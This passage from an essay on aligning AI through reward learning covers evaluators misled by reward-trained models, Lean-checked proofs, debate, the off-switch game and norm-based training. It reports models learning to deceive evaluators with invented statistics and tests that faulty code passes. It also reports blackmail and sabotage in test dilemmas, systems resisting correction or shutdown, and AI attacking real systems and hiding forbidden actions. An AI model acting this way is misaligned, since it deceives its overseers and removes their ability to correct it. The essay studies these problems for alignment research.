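| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators who were wrong 58.5% of the time would have done better by guessing, since a random choice between two answers is wrong half the time.

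The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs afterward. But the outputs had become harder to judge. The first model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, whereas earlier it had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The second wrote more tangled programs, so the students relied on their tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on true correctness, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

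Evaluators more often accepted the model's wrong answers to the questions with complete confidence after its training, which suggests that they may not decline to judge what they don't understand. An automatic detection method that reads a model's internal activity performed at about chance level on Wen and colleagues' model, although it had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

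Current systems are far more capable than these two, so the percentages are out of date. But the pattern persisted in 2026, when the cheap AI judge in Yang and colleagues' experiments gave rising scores to answers full of empty headers. A more capable system will make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may be harder for a person to spot.

### A proof that a machine has checked

In mathematics, a machine can establish that an outcome is correct before anyone understands it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers written by its AI. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that they contain full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is at least as hard as any problem in a large class called NP.

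According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), people had understood almost none of the proofs by the next day. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without help from AI. It relies on an elaborate recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". But the proof also has a version in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Such a check covers every step, down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Three papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

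Lean therefore removes the need for an evaluator who understands the proof, but someone must still state exactly what to prove. Mathematicians had stated this conjecture precisely long before anyone could prove it. The irrelevance theorem covers the opposite case, in which the parties can't describe what they want but know what it would be worth to them.

A checker also can't determine how much a result is worth. Another of OpenAI's papers gives a method for multiplying whole numbers that breaks a barrier from the 1960s. The old limit on running time was proportional to n log n, where n is the length of the numbers. Aaronson gives the new one as n times log n to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For numbers a billion digits long, the smaller exponent alone saves less than a trillionth of the time. This gains nothing for someone who wants faster computers, but it is important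 to someone who wondered whether the barrier was real, and Lean could confirm the formula for both of them. It also takes an expert to see how much a result about quantum computers matters. Aaronson says it could have consequences for the physics of black holes if there were an efficient way to construct one component that the proof only shows to exist.

Experts also disagree about what makes a proof valuable. Hales cares most about the reliability of mathematics, which formal checks increase. DeMillo and Lipton think that separating solving from understanding produces "dead logical artifacts". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight they can share. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified, but he says that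 doing so is basically an appeal to authority.

People may be able to check an outcome long before they understand it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. If they value a proof mainly for its ideas, any rating they give it before then is partly a guess.

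STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started to adapt to papers that even their authors may not understand. Its program committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. For 2027, STOC has limited each author to five submissions and made submissions public, with the authors' names. It also requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work and what is new about it. Reviewers still mainly judge the paper, and they may use AI to help. By November, STOC's public list contained 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

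The video gives reviewers indirect evidence. If an author can explain why a result matters, at least one person has understood it well enough to value it. But reviewers can't question the author in a recorded talk, and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

### Assistants and critics

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for outcomes that people can't judge alone. People first use reward modeling to train assistants on tasks they can judge themselves. The assistants then help people judge a harder task, and the system people train on that task can help them judge an even harder one. For the software installation, one assistant might search for commands that hide error messages, and another might test whether the program runs. The evaluator would read two short reports instead of thousands of log lines.

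The method depends on judging being easier than producing at every level. Leike's essay offers evidence from an AI conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. Their agreement doesn't show that they judge a paper's worth correctly. He also gives examples in which judging is harder than producing. Anyone with the right software can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training an AI model can plant a hidden weakness in it, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick would miss it.

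Mistakes could also accumulate from one level to the next. If each of five levels preserves 95% of correct judgments and nothing repairs the errors, only 77% remain correct at the end. Leike hopes the method will work for long enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, but he doesn't expect it to work indefinitely.

The simplest assistant is a critic that points out flaws. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) cites an early experiment in which written critiques from a language model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided. It also describes a harder test, in which OpenAI researchers had people insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a critic to find them. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, although it was tested on the same kind of bugs it was trained on. The researchers then asked people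 to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. A critic can therefore find flaws well without clearly improving people's final verdicts, which are what a reward model learns from.

Another approach is to train the system to produce work that people can check. Leike describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on school mathematics problems. They trained an "honest" model to solve each problem correctly and convince a small verifier, a "sneaky" model to convince the verifier of a wrong solution, and the verifier to tell the difference. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became more accurate and took less time. When the researchers instead trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. However, the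 honest model solved fewer problems than it could have. Rewarding a system only for proofs that Lean accepts likewise gives it no incentive to write clearly.

Mathematicians already use AI assistance of this kind. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for sensible versions of two claims that the Unique Games proof depends on, and the model assembled them from statements scattered through the paper. She knew the field well enough to judge whether these versions were reasonable, but most people would have had to trust the model.

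### Debate as a source of challenges

Debate can supply the informed challenger that the irrelevance theorem relies on and reward learning usually lacks. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, a person decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. If one system claims an installation succeeded, the other has a reason to find the command that hid the error message, and it may know as much about computers as the first.

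Debate helps most when it reduces a large question to a small one. An evaluator who can't read the whole log can still read the one line that the challenger quotes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), which Wen and colleagues cite, reports an experiment on the same collection of questions about long passages. Two AI systems that could read the passage argued for different answers, and judges who couldn't read it chose between them. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. However, Wen and colleagues point out that most tests of such aids don't include the subtle, misleading errors that training can produce.

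Debate still differs from the theorem's challenge stage because the judge has to decide whether a challenge is valid, so the procedure depends on the judgment it was meant to support. In Maskin's procedure, the buyer's choice settles the dispute, and the court doesn't have to weigh any arguments.

Suppose a challenger gains 1 if the judge upholds a challenge and loses k if the judge rejects it. The challenger then gains on average if the probability of success is above k / (1 + k). Suppose the judge upholds 80% of valid challenges and 60% of invalid ones. If k is 1, the threshold is 50%, and the challenger gains on average by challenging every claim, including honest ones. If k is 2, the threshold is about 67%, so only valid challenges are worth making. If k is 5, the threshold is about 83%, so the challenger stays silent even about lies.

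A designer can therefore make up for a fairly unreliable judge by choosing the right penalty, but only if the judge upholds valid challenges more often than false ones. If she upholds 70% of both, every penalty either encourages both kinds or deters both. It may not be too pessimistic to assume that a judge upholds 60% of false challenges, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted at least 65% of the model's wrong answers to questions after it was trained. But those evaluators heard only one side, and an opponent's replies might have lowered the rate.

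The challenger may also be less independent of the model it challenges than the mine is of the plant, since two copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. And when the dispute is about how valuable a proof is, the challenger may not be able to settle it by quoting a single line.

### Informed judgment as the target

A defender of reward learning could reply that these are only practical obstacles, because the right target is the judgment the evaluator would reach if she understood the outcome, rather than her first reaction. In the installation example, she would value the outcome at −10 if she knew about the hidden failure, so on this view a true payoff exists even though her rating did not reflect it. The irrelevance theorem's premise about payoffs could then still hold, and the remaining task would be to find out what she would say if informed.

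In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make a model answer for a better evaluator than any in its training examples. Each example includes a description of its evaluator, and after training they tell the model to answer for a better one. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. During training, it earned some reward for agreeing with wrong answers, and the description stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers later described a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. The method clearly worked in six of nine runs.

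In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop.

When people can't understand an outcome, they can't check whether the system has the right idea of an informed judgment about it, as they can with a strict evaluator's judgment of 2 + 3 = 6. Harris and colleagues say that a system might learn to report either what it knows to be true or what a person would conclude from the evidence she can see. Both earn the same reward whenever the person is right, so people can't tell from ratings of outcomes they understand which one the system has learned. Lang and colleagues note that nobody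 has yet found a reliable way to ask a system what it knows.

The other objection is that there may be no single informed judgment to aim at. Suppose a research funder who knows no mathematics asks an AI assistant about the new multiplication method. The assistant could say that it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, or that it saves less than a trillionth of the time on numbers a billion digits long. Both statements are true, but the funder may value the result very differently depending on which she hears first. Hearing both might not remove the difference, since people forming a valuation often start from the first figure they see. An assistant that has learned to find flaws will also leave a different impression from one that has learned to explain why a result matters. The assistant can't avoid choosing what to say by telling her everything, because an evaluator with limited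 time can't absorb it all.

How much the choice of briefing matters depends on the outcome. Almost any accurate briefing about the hidden error would lead the user to the same verdict, so a designer can use her informed judgment as a target, even if it is hard to obtain. The designer can check for such agreement by giving different people different accurate briefings and comparing their verdicts. If the verdicts still differ after everyone has had time to ask questions, the designer has to decide which way of informing people should count. The designer cannot infer the answer from the evaluators' ratings, because those ratings depend on how the evaluators were informed.

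## Filling the gaps after the new outcome arrives

Ten years of ratings didn't show how much ash matters to the power plant, because every delivery contained 8% ash. But they imply that coal with 4% ash and 1% sulfur should score 8 + 4h, where h is the unknown weight on ash. If the manager rates the first such delivery at 12, h must be 1.

### Asking while a system is in use

Rating new coal as it arrives matches the theorem's timing, but the program has to detect when to request a rating. It can do this if it records ash, because 4% is outside the range of its earlier data, but not if it records only sulfur, because the delivery then looks ordinary. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble could also trigger a request, though not when they all make the same error.

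Someone also has to choose which comparisons to ask about, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are infinitely many. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, a designer has to think of asking that person to choose between telling the truth and being kind.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formula for when a question is worth its cost. In the simplest case, an AI system knows whether a situation is risky, and a person knows whether she would object to what the system plans to do. In a risky situation, the system should ask only if

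b × (L − c_ov) > c_ask.

Here b is the probability that she would object, L is what she would lose if the action went ahead, c_ov is what she would lose by stepping in, and c_ask is the loss from asking the question. Suppose b is 40%, L is 20, c_ov is 1 and c_ask is 2. Before subtracting c_ask, asking gains 0.4 × (20 − 1) = 7.6 on average. This is more than 2, so the system should ask. If L is only 5, asking gains 0.4 × (5 − 1) = 1.6, which is less than 2, so the system should go ahead without asking.

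Asking about everything would be more burdensome and make each question less useful. If the system asks only in risky situations, she can infer the risk from being asked, but if it asks every time, she can't tell risky situations from safe ones and has to respond to both in the same way.

The formula covers a single decision, so it undervalues an answer that will guide a hundred later purchases. It also requires the system to estimate b and L before anyone has judged the action. A system that wrongly estimates a 1% chance of an objection expects to gain only 0.19 by asking, so it doesn't ask. Feedback during use therefore still depends on some foresight about payoffs.

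An assistant that makes a million decisions a day and asks about 1% of them would need 10,000 answers, which would cost $10,000 a day at a dollar each. AI evaluators could supply them for less than $100, but their judgment may be least reliable on new outcomes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as a limited resource. It models when a system should call on a person and leaves learning what she wants to other methods.

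Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a badly aligned system loses more from being overruled than a well-aligned one does, so a system's willingness to ask questions could also be a sign of good alignment. They warn against simply counting questions, because a strategic system could ask only about actions it expects people to approve.

For some irreversible actions, there is no good time to ask an evaluator for a judgment. After an AI system has deleted a company's only records, she can see how bad the result is but can't undo it. If the system asks beforehand, she can stop it, but she is then judging a plan rather than an outcome, so someone has to tell her what the plan would lead to. That may mean describing a new kind of outcome. A trial can help when a small sample resembles the whole, as one truckload of coal resembles the rest of an order, but nobody can delete the only copy of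 something as a trial.

Other actions happen too fast for a person to judge them first. Evaluators in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to judge a pair of short clips. At four seconds per judgment, a system that made ten decisions a second would need 40 evaluators working at once, and every answer would arrive four seconds late. On an electricity grid, the damage might already have happened by then. The designer could approve a rule in advance, such as disconnecting any line that overheats, but such a rule is a term in a contingent contract.

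For slower and reversible actions, much of the analogy still holds if the system receives feedback during use, provided that it detects what is new and the evaluator can judge it. But the system might resist correction. A party to a contract may demand payment before it gives up the old terms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people might have to "buy out" a powerful future system that scores well under its old reward function. Making the system uncertain about its reward might help, because it would then have a reason to value corrections.

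### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this remedy with a robot that is considering one action. The robot can act immediately, without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it act or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but only she knows what the action is worth.

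Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average. If the robot asks and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she is right with probability q in either case, asking is worth

0.6 × q × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − q) × (−20) = 14q − 8.

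| What the robot does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Asks a judge who is always right | 6 |
| Asks a judge who is right 80% of the time | 3.2 |
| Asks a judge who is right 57% of the time | About 0 |
| Asks a judge who guesses | −1 |

If the judge is right less than about 57% of the time, the robot does better by doing nothing. The evaluators whom a trained language model misled about long passages were right only 41.5% of the time. With a judge of that accuracy, asking would be worth −2.2, less than acting without permission. These figures also assume that asking a question doesn't reduce the payoff. If it reduces the payoff by more than 6, even a perfect judge isn't worth asking.

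Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always judges correctly, asking her is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch, because she would use it only to prevent something bad for her.

The result changes if the judge can make mistakes and the robot is confident. If the robot is 99% sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7, while asking a judge who is right 80% of the time is worth 7.9. She would have to be right more than 98% of the time to make asking worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot with unjustified confidence would ignore a competent adult for the same reason.

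Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of this, a person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Asking her is worth 3.4, slightly more than asking someone with the same overall accuracy whose mistakes don't depend on the stakes. The assumption that higher stakes reduce mistakes is doubtful for unfamiliar outcomes. In the survey about migratory birds, people's answers hardly changed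 when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also examines what happens when the robot can't count on the person to be rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general condition for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with the best alternative, asking gains

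σ² × (average rise in the chance of approval per unit of value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The second term is what the robot would lose if someone pressed the switch at random. If the person's approval doesn't rise with the action's value, the first term is zero and asking can't help. This would be true of someone who has no valuation or can't perceive what matters about the outcome. If her approval depends on how the robot words its question, there may be no true value to measure her accuracy against.

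The off-switch game closely resembles the theorem's second date. Nobody describes the state in advance, the person knows what the action is worth, and her choice reveals part of that value. But her approval shows only that the value is positive, and the robot needs probabilities like 0.6 and 0.4 to decide whether to ask a person who can make mistakes. The game therefore supports the analogy only for actions whose value people can judge before they happen.

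### When the system knows more than the person

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of an older or a newer type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

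| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she doesn't know which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The assistant can do better by running older code without asking and asking only about newer code. She then knows that the code is newer whenever it asks, and agrees only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. An assistant can therefore have a reason to act without asking a person even when she is perfectly rational and it shares her goals.

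If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would refuse both bad combinations and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can safely leave every decision to her if it can pass on everything it has observed. But more limited communication can make the best assistant ask less often, as can giving her more information of her own.

Their proof assumes that she can use whatever she receives, so it doesn't cover incomprehensible outcomes such as the Riemann proof.

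### Terms that nobody wrote

The human mover avoids the vase without asking the owner, although her contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that courts and customs supply implied terms. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose future work, face criticism or feel guilty. She can also expect protection from unreasonable demands, such as having to finish the job after the owner has locked her out. Because both parties can predict roughly how others would fill gaps in the contract, they don't have to fill them all themselves. Sometimes they leave gaps deliberately, expecting a court to have better information later.

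Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI alignment will need similar help from outside the reward function. But they think building a community's norms into a system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase. If the vase is sacred, even the patients may believe that breaking it will make them less likely to recover. They propose that the system should learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and count that condemnation against those actions, rather than store fixed rules. They distinguish this from learning preferences, because norms emerge from a group and don't reduce to its members' individual preferences.

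The court in Maskin and Tirole's theorem checks which actions are feasible and enforces what the parties' own choices reveal, whereas a court that supplies implied terms must decide what is reasonable. The contract then depends on general descriptions of good conduct that other people have built up over time. These can cover things that ratings of results miss. For instance, a norm against lying rules out inventing a complaint to get a user a refund, even if she is happy with the refund.

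As in the theorem, a judge can rule on a new kind of damage after it occurs. But the mover has to predict the ruling before she acts, much as a reward model has to predict an evaluator's rating. Precedents help her predict rulings about vases, but perhaps not about something unlike any earlier case. She also has to know which community's norms apply. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that suggests an evening at a bar in a region where alcohol is illegal.

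### Written principles with reasons

Some developers give their systems written principles, but these have gaps too. Stanczak and colleagues note that a rule against "harmful bias" doesn't specify what counts as harmful or as bias. Edelman and colleagues say vague principles need constant patching when they fail in new contexts, such as when AI moderators ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

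They have a different objection to preferences, which record what people choose but not why. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They want AI systems to represent people's reasons so the systems can apply the same values in new situations. If a user wanted to be healthy for the sake of "vitality and joy", an assistant with that information would not simply try to lengthen her life. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

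*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasons help. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out how they should behave and why. The researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens (words or parts of words).

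| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in dilemmas similar to the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar refusals, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples in the first row all showed the right behavior, but they helped much less than examples that also explained it, even when the sets were the same size. The last row is the most relevant here because in its examples a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This small set worked as well as a set 28 times as large that closely resembled the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the misbehavior rate was 19%.

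The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated assessment of misaligned behavior. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehavior on that assessment, so designers who looked only at the test would have been misled.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Gains from this kind of training also survived later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a related study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that teaching a model its written specification improves how later alignment training generalizes.

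Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't "enumerate and train on every possible scenario". Their results are good evidence that reasons can partly replace such a list. But designers who use written principles instead of judgments of outcomes still have to describe what matters and why, even if they don't have to list situations.

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encourages this. In December 2026, seven months after their study, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The success with advice therefore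 looks like a promising exception.

The success also involved familiar wrongs, such as blackmail, which people had named and agreed was wrong long before anyone trained an AI system. But a principle against harming users doesn't settle whether years of daily conversation with an AI companion have harmed someone who says she is happy. People would have to decide what they think of that outcome before they could explain their reasons to a machine.
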